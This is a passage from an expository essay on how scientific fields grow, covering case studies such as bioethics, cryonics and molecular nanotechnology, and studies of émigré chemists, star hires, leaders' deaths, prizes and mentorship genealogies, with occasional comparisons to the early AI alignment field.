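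Some cryptographers objected to parts of the argument. Rogaway had criticized differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person, because it seems to treat the owner of the data as the good guy. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, told him that an organization can use it to protect people from its own analysts, and that in one version everyone keeps their own data. Rogaway replied that efficiency and the authorities' wish to hold data would nearly always lead to a central database. Other academics told him that their field deserved credit for privacy tools such as Tor, which hides what people do online, because the underlying ideas came from cryptography. He partly agreed, but said such tools had come from elsewhere and used only old, basic techniques.

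Others were sympathetic. *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, asked whether the failure lay in computer security more broadly, or in getting good research into use, but tended to agree with him. One commenter replied that cryptographers had produced very little for anyone to use. In *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, alinush, who was a graduate student at the time, recalled being reassured by the essay while trying to find a direction as a researcher. People who blog about an essay are more likely than most to have been moved by it, so these responses are weak evidence of the field's general opinion.

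Rogaway's own examples show that the inheritance did not hold for everyone. He was Micali's student, and he names Rivest and Shamir among the cryptographers who worked on practical privacy long before it was fashionable. In May 2014, a year and a half before his lecture, IACR members adopted a resolution repudiating mass surveillance. Real World Cryptography, a separate conference that began in 2012 to bring researchers together with developers of working systems, was drawing more people than CRYPTO by 2015.

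## Fields built on purpose, and two that stalled

Historians write about molecular biology, computer science and cryptography because those fields grew, which can make their founders look more important than they were. If 100 specialties were proposed, 90 with energetic founders and 10 without, and one in ten of each group succeeded, nine of the ten successes would have had energetic founders. A historian who studied only those ten might conclude that energetic founders make a field succeed, although in this example they make no difference. To see that, the historian would also have to study the 90 failures, 81 of which had energetic founders.

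Few people write histories of failed fields. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) includes two such fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, among its eight cases. Muehlhauser did the work for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which later also studied what brings people into AI safety careers. He chose the cases mostly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it looked in mid-2016, and because good histories of them were available. He had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so he had experience leading a small field that many established scientists doubted. He studied only bioethics closely and warned that his impressions of the other cases were even more likely to be mistaken.

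His choice of cases reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it. Most of the eight grew, and several, such as environmentalism, were political movements for which research was only part of the work. The two failures were also unusually famous, whereas a specialty that died early and in obscurity would have left no histories for him to read.

### Bioethics

Bioethics deals with moral questions in medicine and biology, such as who should get a scarce treatment and what patients must know before they take part in an experiment. Until the 1960s, American doctors mostly handled these questions themselves. Theologians and philosophers then began to work on them full-time, largely at two new institutes. Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center near New York in 1969, with money from donors including the Rockefeller family and foundation. The Kennedy Foundation paid for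 the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened at Georgetown University in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. They paid for the usual things, such as fellowships, workshops, a journal and university programs, and he thinks they "got lucky" with how much these achieved. In a 1972 survey of American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of medical schools required one.

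He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the early donors, though he says it is hard to know. The founders had not expected such growth. Callahan recalled that they had planned for a staff of four or five at most, but the Hastings Center had 15 by the end of the 1970s.

Much of the demand for bioethicists came from events they had not caused. Kidney dialysis and heart transplants forced hospitals to make new kinds of choices. In 1966 Henry Beecher exposed abuses in medical experiments, and in 1972 the public learned that a government study in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Government commissions and courts then needed experts on ethics. Outside events also helped ethics committees spread to more hospitals than a small group of scholars could have persuaded one at a time. In 1983 only 4.3 percent of larger hospitals had a committee.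 A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and two years later 60 percent of hospitals had one.

The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that Europe had the same new technology as the United States but did not give bioethicists the same authority. He attributes the difference to doctors. From 1903 through the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each physician to interpret its ethical principles, so judges and officials had to look elsewhere for guidance. European medical societies kept control of the subject. The Dutch society, for example, negotiated the rules for euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in any major decision. Technology alone therefore probably did not create the field, but the comparison doesn't show how much was due to the doctors' neglect and how much to the foundations' money,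 because the United States had both.

The early bioethicists' influence on what doctors learned is easier to see. Publishers had no market for an ethics textbook until medical schools began to require a course. When they did, instructors found *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had written at the Kennedy Institute and published in 1979. It analyzes cases with four principles: autonomy (respecting patients' choices), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. According to Baker, generations of medical students therefore learned to think in these terms instead of the medical association's. Beauchamp and Childress probably did little to make schools teach ethics, but they had a large founder effect on what the schools taught.

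Another textbook might have taught something similar. Evans (2000), in *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism*, traces the appeal of the four principles to a Western belief that people far from a public decision should be able to follow and check it. A few clear principles suit that purpose whoever writes them down. They were also easy to teach, as First Things' *A Matter of Principles?* notes. A federal commission adopted three similar principles for research on human subjects in its Belmont Report. Beauchamp was the report's main author and was working on the textbook at the same time, so the report is weak evidence that officials wanted this kind of ethics anyway.

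The theologians arrived first but had less lasting influence. Many more philosophers entered the field after a conference in 1974, and Callahan recalled a constant struggle to get them even to tolerate theologians at project meetings. The founder effect in bioethics came from later entrants whose book was available when the schools needed one.

### Law and economics

Muehlhauser's account of the conservative legal movement, which draws on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, describes another field that people built on purpose. Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyze legal rules, began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Henry Manne then raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and for fellowships that put economists through law school. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools.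 By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one of his seminars.

Manne looks like a founder who greatly multiplied his field's growth, but he had a lot of help. Conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programs, other law schools wanted them too. The work was also unusually rewarding. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered that "doing great work was easy", and that a major law review once accepted an article four days after he had the idea.

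The same movement also had an early failure. Conservative donors put millions of dollars into public interest law firms. The first firms had committed people but were badly organized for the job. They specialized by region and depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government favors suited them. Newer firms that specialized by issue later won important Supreme Court cases. Because the early firms were trying to win lawsuits, their record is weak evidence about how to recruit researchers.

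### Cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Evan Cooper founded the first cryonics organization in 1963, and it grew slowly over the next two years, according to EBSCO. In 1964 Robert Ettinger published *The Prospect of Immortality*, which made the idea widely known. He expected it to spread much faster than it did. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* reports that only scattered amateurs and lone researchers took it up.

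*The case for cryonics* (Moen, 2015), Muehlhauser's source, says about 250 people had been preserved at the time. By late 2024 the total was around 500 (Fortune, 2024). These figures count customers, so they are only a rough guide to the amount of research. The recent growth may also have come from outside the field. *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics*, a supporter's post on the blog Fight Aging!, attributes it to enthusiasm for research on aging, a tiny fraction of which spilled over into cryonics.

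Muehlhauser suggests that the founders of cryonics and of molecular nanotechnology held back their fields. They sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and dismissed neighboring sciences, which for cryonics meant cryobiology, the study of living things at low temperatures. Cryobiologists resented the publicity and shut out the cryonicists, who lost their most natural recruits. Muehlhauser stresses that he is very unsure of this, and that doubts about whether the science could work might entirely explain the fields' slow growth.

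Most of his evidence for the hostility comes from *Cold War* (Darwin 1991). Mike Darwin is a cryonicist who calls himself one of the "generals" in the conflict, so he is not a neutral source, but he quotes letters and minutes from the other side. In 1982 the members of the Society for Cryobiology voted overwhelmingly for new bylaws that let its board reject or expel anyone who froze the dead in the hope of reviving them. In 1985 the board refused to publish two research abstracts by cryonicists about cooling dogs, although the work had nothing to do with freezing the dead.

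But Darwin's dates only partly fit Muehlhauser's explanation. In the 1960s, several cryobiologists were friendly. Arthur Rowe, later one of the sternest critics, gave advice by telephone in 1968 on how to freeze a patient. Armand Karow wrote a column for a cryonics newsletter for nearly two years, and as late as March 1969 five cryobiologists sat on the movement's scientific advisory council. Cryonics grew slowly even then. Darwin also says that cryonicists criticized cryobiologists only mildly until the mid-1980s, after the vote to exclude them. He has a reason to remember his own side as polite, but if he is right, cryonicists' rudeness cannot have started the quarrel.

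The movement's small size may also have contributed to the hostility. Ettinger and another veteran told Darwin that cryobiologists would have supported cryonics, or at least kept quiet, if it had grown large enough to pay for their research. In 1974 the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman offered to test the cryonicists' methods, and they turned him down for lack of money.

Both fields probably lost some researchers later because of the quarrel. Darwin reports that a well-known specialist in organ freezing was threatened with dismissal in 1981 over his ties to cryonics. The cryobiologist Peter Mazur warned the society's lawyer that association with "body-freezers" might drive away members and discourage valuable newcomers. If Mazur was right, the cryonicists' net multiplier for cryobiology was negative.

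### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that tiny machines called assemblers could build almost anything, including more assemblers, by placing atoms precisely. His 1986 book brought the idea to a wide public. A small number of people campaigned for it over the next three decades, but it had still attracted little funding or scientific attention when Muehlhauser wrote.

The field suffered its worst setback within a few days in December 2003. *Chemical and Engineering News* published an exchange of letters in which the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told Drexler that molecular assembly was impossible. Two days later, President George W. Bush signed an act that provided $3.7 billion for molecular-scale research but set aside nothing for Drexler's program. Most of the money went to variations on conventional chemistry that could produce new materials. The New Atlantis'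 *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* likewise describes most of what researchers call nanotechnology as work on tiny particles and new materials.

Drexler may therefore have helped a large field grow without having much influence on what it studied, the reverse of the textbook writers in bioethics. A journalist whom Muehlhauser quotes calls nanotechnology the field Drexler "had inspired". But many of its chemists and materials scientists would presumably have done similar work under another name, in which case he mainly gave them a label that helped them raise money.

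### Hostile neighbors or unpromising science

Smalley's letters contained both possible explanations for the failure. He objected on technical grounds, and he accused Drexler of frightening the world with talk of assemblers that escape and devour everything. Cryonics also had both problems by the 1970s, doubtful science and hostility from neighboring fields, so these two cases alone cannot show which problem mattered more.

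Bioethics faced hostility from people in neighboring fields, but there was plenty of demand for it. At a Senate hearing in 1968, the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard said that an outside commission on ethics would be "an insult to your doctors". His teacher Owen Wangensteen could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers could help. The field grew anyway, because its members could get money and posts from foundations, courts and government without the surgeons' approval. In the 1960s, some people in neighboring fields were friendly to cryonics, but it grew little. Both comparisons support the simpler explanation that the two stalled fields offered scientists too little they could use or build on.

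Popular outreach did not stall other fields. Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*, which grew out of public lectures, brought physicists into molecular biology. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* sold millions of copies, and more than half of the roughly 40 animal welfare leaders surveyed by a colleague of Muehlhauser named it as what had first influenced them. An advocacy movement needs a sympathetic public more than a science does. But physicists who read Schrödinger could also start phage experiments that gave results within hours, while a cryonics researcher could not expect to see anyone revived in their career.

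Two surveys address the separate question of whether revival is possible. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about a brain preserved successfully with one of the best current methods. Their median estimate was a 41 percent chance that it would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), by the same researchers, asked 334 American physicians about a patient preserved almost perfectly within minutes of cardiac arrest. Their median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that enough memory and personality would survive for revival to be possible one day.

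These figures would probably be lower if scientists had dismissed the idea outright. But one of the three researchers works for a foundation that promotes preservation, and at most 12 percent of the neuroscientists contacted replied, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented. Both surveys also concern ideal conditions and methods far better than those of the 1960s. A young cryobiologist in 1970 could have been right to think cryonics a poor career, even if preserved brains do turn out to keep memories.

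Energetic early entrants are therefore not enough to make a field grow. Ettinger, Darwin and Drexler campaigned for decades and had the public's attention. In terms of the contagion model, they made many contacts, but few scientists were susceptible. The two failures cannot show whether a field needs such people, because both fields had them.

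## What happens to entry when a leader arrives, dies or wins a prize

To test whether a field needs leaders, a researcher would have to add or remove one in some fields and leave similar fields alone. Nobody can run that experiment, but outside events sometimes come close to it. The Nazi government drove chemists out of Germany, and some continued their work in the United States. Some eminent scientists die while their laboratories are still active. A prize jury honors one topic and passes over another that had been growing just as fast.

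Economists estimate the effect of a leader's arrival, death or prize by comparing the affected fields with similar ones over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a field gained 30 newcomers a year before a leader arrived and 50 a year afterwards, while similar fields went from 30 to 40. The field would presumably have reached 40 anyway, so economists credit the leader with the other 10 newcomers a year. This comes closer to a net multiplier than a family tree can, because it includes an estimate of what would have happened without the leader. It overstates the effect if the leader came because the field was about to grow, or if the leader drew newcomers away from the similar fields.

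### Chemists driven out of Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of all civil servants, including university teachers, who were "not of Aryan descent". *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) covers all 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities. The government dismissed 93 of them by 1941, and 26 of those 93 found work in the United States. Chemistry suits this kind of study because chemists patent much of what they invent, whereas the work of émigré physicists on the atomic bomb was mostly secret.

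The US patent office sorts inventions into classes, such as electrolysis, and the researchers treated each class as a research field. German and Austrian academic chemists took out US patents in 166 classes between 1920 and 1970. The émigrés had at least one patent in 60 of these classes, and the other 106 serve as the comparison. The counts of patents by American inventors exclude the émigrés' own patents.

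| Average per class and year | 1920–1932 | 1933–1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents by US inventors, émigrés' classes | 149 | 287 |
| Patents by US inventors, other classes | 218 | 249 |
| Inventors with no earlier patent, émigrés' classes | 92 | 112 |
| Inventors with no earlier patent, other classes | 144 | 109 |

American patenting rose by 138 patents a year in the average émigré class and by about 30 in the average comparison class, a difference of 108. Moser and colleagues put the effect at 75 patents a year, or 31 percent of the comparison average, after allowing for each class's age and foreign patenting and for agreements between companies to pool their patents.

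This figure could still be wrong, because the émigrés settled on many of their fields after they arrived. The effect would look too large if they moved into fields that were about to boom, and too small if prejudice kept them out of the best fields. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The researchers therefore made a second estimate with an instrumental variable, something that influenced which fields the émigrés worked in but had no other connection with the later growth of American patenting. They used the patent classes in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when none of them could have been choosing topics to suit an American career.

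A class with one of these early patents was 34 percentage points more likely to become an émigré class. After 1933, American inventors produced about 58 more patents a year in classes with an early patent than in classes without one. If the early patents affected American patenting only by bringing émigrés into a class, the 34-point increase accounts for all 58 extra patents. Raising the chance of having an émigré from zero to 100 percent would then add 58/0.34, or about 170 patents a year, which is 71 percent of the comparison average.

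Moser and colleagues think the second estimate is larger partly because the émigrés ended up in weaker fields. Mistakes in sorting classes into émigré and other fields would also pull the simpler estimate toward zero. The 71 percent applies only to classes that émigrés worked in because of what dismissed chemists had done in Germany, and imported expertise may have mattered most there. The 71 percent estimate is also much less precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 23 to 118 percent, so the gap between 31 and 71 could be chance.

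The extra patents came mainly from new people. About 58 more inventors a year entered each émigré class than the comparison predicted, an increase of 35 percent, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors who had been active before 1933 gained nothing from the émigrés' arrival. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whom Moser and colleagues cite, found that established American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same fields arrived following the Soviet Union's collapse, possibly because the two groups competed for limited journal space.

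Shared patents link some of the newcomers to the émigrés. Forty-seven people shared a patent with an émigré. Together they had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, and 83 percent of the later ones were purely in the émigrés' classes. Another 154 people shared a patent with one of the 47, and they produced 1,529 patents after 1933. Moser and colleagues conclude that the professors trained younger Americans, who then trained others.

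Taken literally, though, the estimates imply a larger effect than 26 professors could have caused. An extra 44 first-time inventors a year in each of 60 classes adds up to about 100,000 people by 1970, or nearly 4,000 for each émigré. The two circles of co-inventors account for only about 1 percent of the roughly 170,000 extra patents that the 31 percent estimate implies.

Part of the explanation is that younger chemists also moved to the United States. Moser and colleagues found 34 of them, who patented mostly in the same classes as the professors. The professors must also have taught many people who never shared a patent with them.

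The comparison may also count some people twice. The number of first-time inventors rose by 20 a year in the émigrés' classes and fell by 35 in the others. Some of the fall is an artifact, because the records begin in 1920 and everyone who patented that year counts as new. A young chemist who chose an émigré class over one of the others would count as both a gain for the first group and a loss for the second. *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary for general readers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the increase to a shift in the fields that new scientists chose. Moser and colleagues read it as an overall increase in invention because most entrants were new to patenting, but some of those entrants might otherwise have started in another field.

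Finally, some of the émigrés' classes may already have been growing before 1933. When the researchers let each class continue its own earlier trend, the estimates for many individual years were no longer statistically significant, and a similar check on the second method suggested that its main estimates were too high. The émigrés very probably drew Americans into their fields, but the estimate of 31 percent is much less certain.

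### Departments that hire a star

The émigrés were forced to leave Germany. Most leading scientists move because a department has made them an offer, and a department that can afford a leading scientist can often afford other good people too.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, studied evolutionary biology at 140 universities in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008. They treated everyone at a university who published on the subject as one department, and defined a star as someone in the top 10 percent by citations from the field's main journals. Of the 140 departments, 106 hired their first star in this period. They compared these with the departments that had not yet hired a star in a given year, including the 34 that never did.

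After a star arrived, the rest of the department produced 46 percent more per scientist, with papers weighted by citations. Existing members did not improve on average. Nearly all the gain came from later recruits, whose records when they joined were 64 percent better than those of earlier recruits.

But the departments recruited only 2.8 percent more people in the three years after the star came than in the three years before, and they did not grow once the researchers allowed for existing trends. The typical recruit had already been publishing at another university for almost ten years, so one department's gain was largely another's loss. Agrawal and colleagues lean toward this "zero-sum" reading too. A star who improves a department this way may have a net multiplier of about zero for evolutionary biology as a whole.

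Stars did affect the quality of recruits, which roughly quintupled among those who had cited the star's work and rose by about half among the others. Colleagues already in the department who worked on the star's topics became more productive. The rest may have become slightly less productive, perhaps because money and posts went to the star's area.

The researchers checked in several ways whether the star caused the improvement. Departments were not already improving before the star arrived. Developmental biology at the same universities, which would have shared in any general increase in funds, did not improve when evolutionary biology hired a star. Controlling for research grants made little difference. The researchers still advise caution, because a star may negotiate for extra posts or bring chosen colleagues along, and the comparison with developmental biology would not detect a gift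 made only to evolutionary biology.

The dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany shows what happens when researchers leave. Agrawal and colleagues cite work on the affected departments by Fabian Waldinger, one of the three economists who studied the émigrés. He found that the scientists who remained were no less productive without their former colleagues, but the departments declined for a long time because they could no longer attract people as good as those they had lost. This agrees with the American result, and it does not depend on a star's choice of where to go.

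### When a leader dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) takes its title from a remark by the physicist Max Planck, who thought that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. The study covers 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Half died at 61 or younger. On average, they had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million in grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

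The researchers needed to define each scientist's fields without relying on who worked with whom. They started with every paper from the five years before death that listed the scientist as last author, the position biologists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each one, a search program found the papers most similar in their words and subject headings, and that set became a subfield. For example, one subfield was based on a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died of cancer in 2003.

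This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a leader. For comparison, the researchers built 31,142 more in the same way around living stars of about the same age, starting from papers published in the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations.

After a leader died, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The total rose because co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the papers. A subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, 11 by co-authors and 89 by others, would produce about 9 and 97, or 106 in all.

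The direct estimate of the total increase is 5.2 percent, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change. It also omits the leader's own papers, which stopped. So the evidence that the leader's death changed who worked in the subfield is much clearer than the evidence that it changed the subfield's size.

The additional papers came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the leader's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on research from elsewhere and mostly did not build on the leader's work. The number of their papers among the most cited 1 percent of all biomedical papers rose by 38 percent, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. A leader's founder effect on a subfield's ideas may therefore weaken when the leader dies.

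Science as a whole did not gain researchers, because the newcomers had already been doing research elsewhere while a living leader kept them out of one small area. They published no more in total than comparable scientists did, so they must have been writing less on other subjects.

### The leader as gatekeeper

Azoulay and colleagues' figures suggest that the same person can recruit some people to a field and deter others. A leader who runs a large laboratory trains students, shares materials and gives collaborators reasons to keep working on the subject. An outsider may expect the laboratory to reach the best results first, or the leader's friends to review any rival's papers. A gatekeeper, in this sense, is someone whose position affects who can enter a field, whether or not they mean to keep anyone out.

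There is little sign that the leaders blocked people directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review NIH grants, and only three were journal editors. Outsiders may instead have been reluctant to compete with someone so eminent, an explanation that Azoulay and colleagues favor and call "Goliath's shadow". Papers by outsiders rose by 13 percent after the death of a leader in the more-cited half of the group, but by only about 4 percent after the death of one in the less-cited half.

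After a leader dies, the leader's collaborators may still keep outsiders out of the subfield. Among the more eminent half of leaders, papers by outsiders rose by 14 percent after the death if few of the leader's co-authors had served on NIH panels, but did not rise if many had. Outsiders also seemed to avoid subfields whose members mostly wrote papers with one another. These patterns all fit the explanation, but most of the differences are not statistically significant, and the subfields with powerful co-authors may have differed in other ways.

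Newcomers may have had reasons to enter other than no longer fearing a famous name. NIH grants to the leader's co-authors fell by 23 percent and grants to others rose by 12 percent, so outsiders may have entered because there was less competition for money. Entry also rose most in subfields where the leader's work had been losing momentum. Outsiders may have seen good problems there that the leader was neglecting, although it would then be odd that they waited until the leader died.

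Gatekeeping can also help a field. Azoulay and colleagues point out that it may let members of a new field build on shared assumptions and methods, and that the hope of controlling a field may encourage people to take the risk of starting one. The phage treaty established such shared methods, though it also narrowed the field.

### Topics that win prizes

A prize changes a topic's standing without adding or removing any researchers. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines.

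Each prizewinning topic was matched with five topics in the same discipline that had not won a prize. In the ten years before the award, the two groups grew almost identically on six measures, including papers, citations, newcomers and the number of leading scientists. Ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics had 40 percent more papers than the matched topics, 37 percent more new entrants and 47 percent more star scientists (the most cited 5 percent in the discipline). They also kept 55 percent more of the people already working on them.

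Forty-six percent of the entrants were publishing for the first time. The rest had already published on something else, so much of the growth came from people changing topics.

Prizewinning topics also varied widely around these averages. Only 60 percent outgrew their own matched topics, when about half would have done so by chance. On average, topics did not suffer after a prize, although some scholars had expected prizes to put people off, since an award can suggest that the best work on a topic is over and winners often move on to something new.

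The main doubt is whether the prizes caused the growth or the juries foresaw it. Jury members are usually experts who hear about new results at conferences and know what the best students want to work on. Two topics can have the same publication record over ten years even though experts know that one has just had a breakthrough. If the jury chooses that one, it will outgrow the other even if nobody outside the jury hears of the prize. Jin and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out, and they describe the link between prizes and growth as non-causal.

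The timing gives some support to the idea of foresight. Prizewinning topics began to pull ahead in the year after the award. A newcomer has to choose a problem, do the research and get a paper through review, and in biology review alone takes most of a year. Many of the first additional papers were therefore probably under way before the jury announced the award. The gap kept widening for ten years, and the prize could well have contributed to the later widening.

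Two other findings fit either explanation. Growth was greater when the winner had started on the topic recently, which could be because prizes help young topics most or because juries can spot young topics that are about to grow. And in a subset of 2,853 topics with NIH grants, prizewinning topics had no more NIH funding than the matched topics before the award, and their funding stayed level afterwards. NIH money is therefore unlikely to have caused the growth, but this doesn't show whether the prize caused it or the jury foresaw it. Topics that narrowly missed a prize, for example by a single vote, would provide better evidence.

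### Why arrivals and deaths can both bring people in

A field can attract newcomers both when a leader arrives and when one dies, because a death does not undo an arrival. The émigré chemists brought skills to fields in which Americans had been relatively weak, much as Dyson brought Feynman's diagrams to departments that could not learn them from print. When Herskowitz died, his papers, methods and former students remained. The study of deaths therefore measures only the effect of a scientist's continued presence, usually late in life, and not how many people the scientist brought into the field over a whole career. The same scientist could have a large positive net multiplier at 35 and a slightly negative one at 60.

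The prize study raises a similar puzzle, because a prize makes a leader more eminent, and outsiders seemed to avoid the most eminent leaders. The results may differ because the prize study looked at broader fields. The prizewinning topics were broad enough to have their own Wikipedia pages, while the average subfield in the study of deaths contained only 76 papers when the leader died. Young scientists may take a prize as a sign that the whole topic has good prospects and enter it, but still avoid the problems that the winner's laboratory is working on.

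In all these cases, much of the growth probably came from people who would have done research anyway. The outsiders who entered after a death came from other subfields, the star's new colleagues came from other universities, and over half of the entrants to prizewinning topics had already published on other topics. The émigrés are the most likely to have created new inventors, but some of those inventors may otherwise have patented in a different class.

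### From established science to a field of a few dozen people

These studies all concern established science. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, with shared training, journals and sources of funding. When a leader's death made a subfield more inviting, thousands of qualified people could notice. A field of thirty people, such as AI alignment in its early years, has no comparable pool of researchers nearby. Most of the people who could do the work may never have heard of it, so a leader's death would be less likely to bring in newcomers.

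Collaborators also matter more in a tiny field. In the life sciences, the leader's co-authors wrote about 11 percent of a subfield's papers. If they had written half, and the leader's death had changed their output and everyone else's by the same percentages as before, the total would have fallen by 6 percent instead of rising by about 5. With those percentages, the total falls whenever co-authors write more than about 29 percent of the papers, which must be common in fields where almost everyone has worked with the founder. The percentages would surely differ in a new field, so this calculation shows only that the life sciences result could easily be reversed.

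A new field's leader is also less likely to be eminent enough to deter newcomers. The deterrent effect in medicine was clear only for the more eminent half of a group who were all stars, and the founder of an obscure specialty usually has few citations and no large laboratory. But if the field has a single funder that relies on the founder's advice, the founder may have much more direct control over who gets in than the 452 life scientists did. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields where people collaborate differently.

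The study of star hires applies to a new specialty only if the number of posts is fixed. A well-known scientist who joins may persuade a university or donor to pay for extra posts, so newcomers would not just fill places that others would have taken. The prize study covered only topics that had at least one researcher with ten papers and a jury willing to honor the work, and a field of thirty people may have neither.

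The émigrés' arrival is probably the best guide to a young field, because they brought knowledge that few local people had and that was easier to learn from a teacher than from a journal. Even so, the average émigré class was 85 years old in 1932, and American inventors were already taking out about 150 patents a year in it. Companies also wanted chemists and could pay them. If a founder trains ten students in a subject that nobody will employ them to study, most of them may leave, however good the teaching.

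## Who trained whom and who hired whom

In established specialties, researchers can count how many of a mentor's students stay in the field and train students of their own. Volunteers have recorded who supervised whom for hundreds of thousands of scientists, and staff lists show which universities later hired them.

### What an academic family tree records

The two main databases are the Mathematics Genealogy Project and the Academic Family Tree. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) compares them. The mathematics database had about 230,000 entries at the time. It lists only doctoral supervisors, and its staff review every edit. The Academic Family Tree began in 2005 with neuroscience and had grown by then to about 700,000 entries in 61 fields. It also lists postdoctoral mentors, but it relies on the public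 for its entries, so it has more gaps and covers Americans and recent researchers better than others.

Both databases record only who trained whom, so they can give a gross multiplier but not a net one. They also don't show directly who gave up research, so analysts usually treat people who never train anyone as having dropped out. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) counts anyone without a trainee 25 years after graduating as a dropout, though it notes that some of them may still publish.

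Academic family trees also make distant ancestors look very influential. *The Nobel Family* (2023) traces the teachers of all 727 winners of the Nobel prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics. Lord Rayleigh, who won the physics prize in 1904, is an academic ancestor of 31 percent of them. Emmanuel Stupanus, a professor in seventeenth-century Basel, is an ancestor of 92 percent, though science would presumably have advanced without him. Craig Mello, who won the medicine prize in 2006, has about 50 other laureates among his academic ancestors, and each of them could count him as a descendant.

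### Whether prolific mentors train prolific mentors

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, the years for which the genealogy project's records were most reliable. The numbers of students they trained fit a mixture of two groups. One group averaged 9.8 students each, and the other averaged 0.47, presumably because many of its members left academia or never had the chance to supervise. These averages hardly changed over the 60 years. The share in the first group changed dramatically, which Malmgren and colleagues connect with the world wars, the start of the Cold War and increases in university funding. Outside events seem to have affected how many mathematicians became regular supervisors, but not how many students each regular supervisor trained.

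To test whether mentors influenced how many students their own students would train, the researchers compared the real family tree with random ones. The random trees kept everyone's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had trained whom. If mentors had no such influence, the real tree should look like the random ones.

When a mentor trained at least ten students, those from the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29 percent more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31 percent fewer. Students whose mentors trained only one or two people went on to train 37 percent more students than expected.

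So prolific mentors did not consistently produce students who became prolific mentors. If the students from the middle third of a mentor's career were about average, the first two effects roughly cancel over the whole career. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy mentors may give each student less attention later in their careers, or that ambitious students may seek out promising mentors early. The result for mentors with only one or two students may partly reflect how people fill in the database, because an obscure mathematician is more likely to have an entry if a former student became prominent and later generations looked up their academic ancestors.

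In the life sciences, Liénard and colleagues found a simpler pattern. They identified 18,856 combinations of a trainee, a doctoral supervisor and a postdoctoral mentor. About 60 percent of the trainees never trained anyone. They then fitted a statistical model to about 2,100 combinations that had good enough records, all with trainees who had finished by 2007. For each extra person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, the trainee's odds of ever training someone were 8.9 percent higher, and trainees who did become mentors trained people at a 2.6 percent higher rate.

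The best single predictor of whether a trainee became a mentor was the year they finished, closely followed by their own mentor's record. People who finished later were less likely to become mentors, which Liénard and colleagues attribute to a long decline in the number of independent posts open to postdocs.

Trainees also did better if their two mentors had worked on dissimilar subjects and their own work resembled both. The results were less encouraging in *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020), a study of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Scientists who had several supervisors tended to train more students later. Those whose supervisors came from different specialties were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none. This may be relevant to new specialties, whose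 first students often have to combine two older subjects.

### Mentors choose their students

Some of these patterns could appear even if mentors taught their students nothing. Suppose a famous professor picks the best of fifty applicants and a less famous colleague takes one of the others. The famous professor's student will probably do better, even if neither professor helps their student. Students choose too, and the most ambitious may apply only to people whose students have done well.

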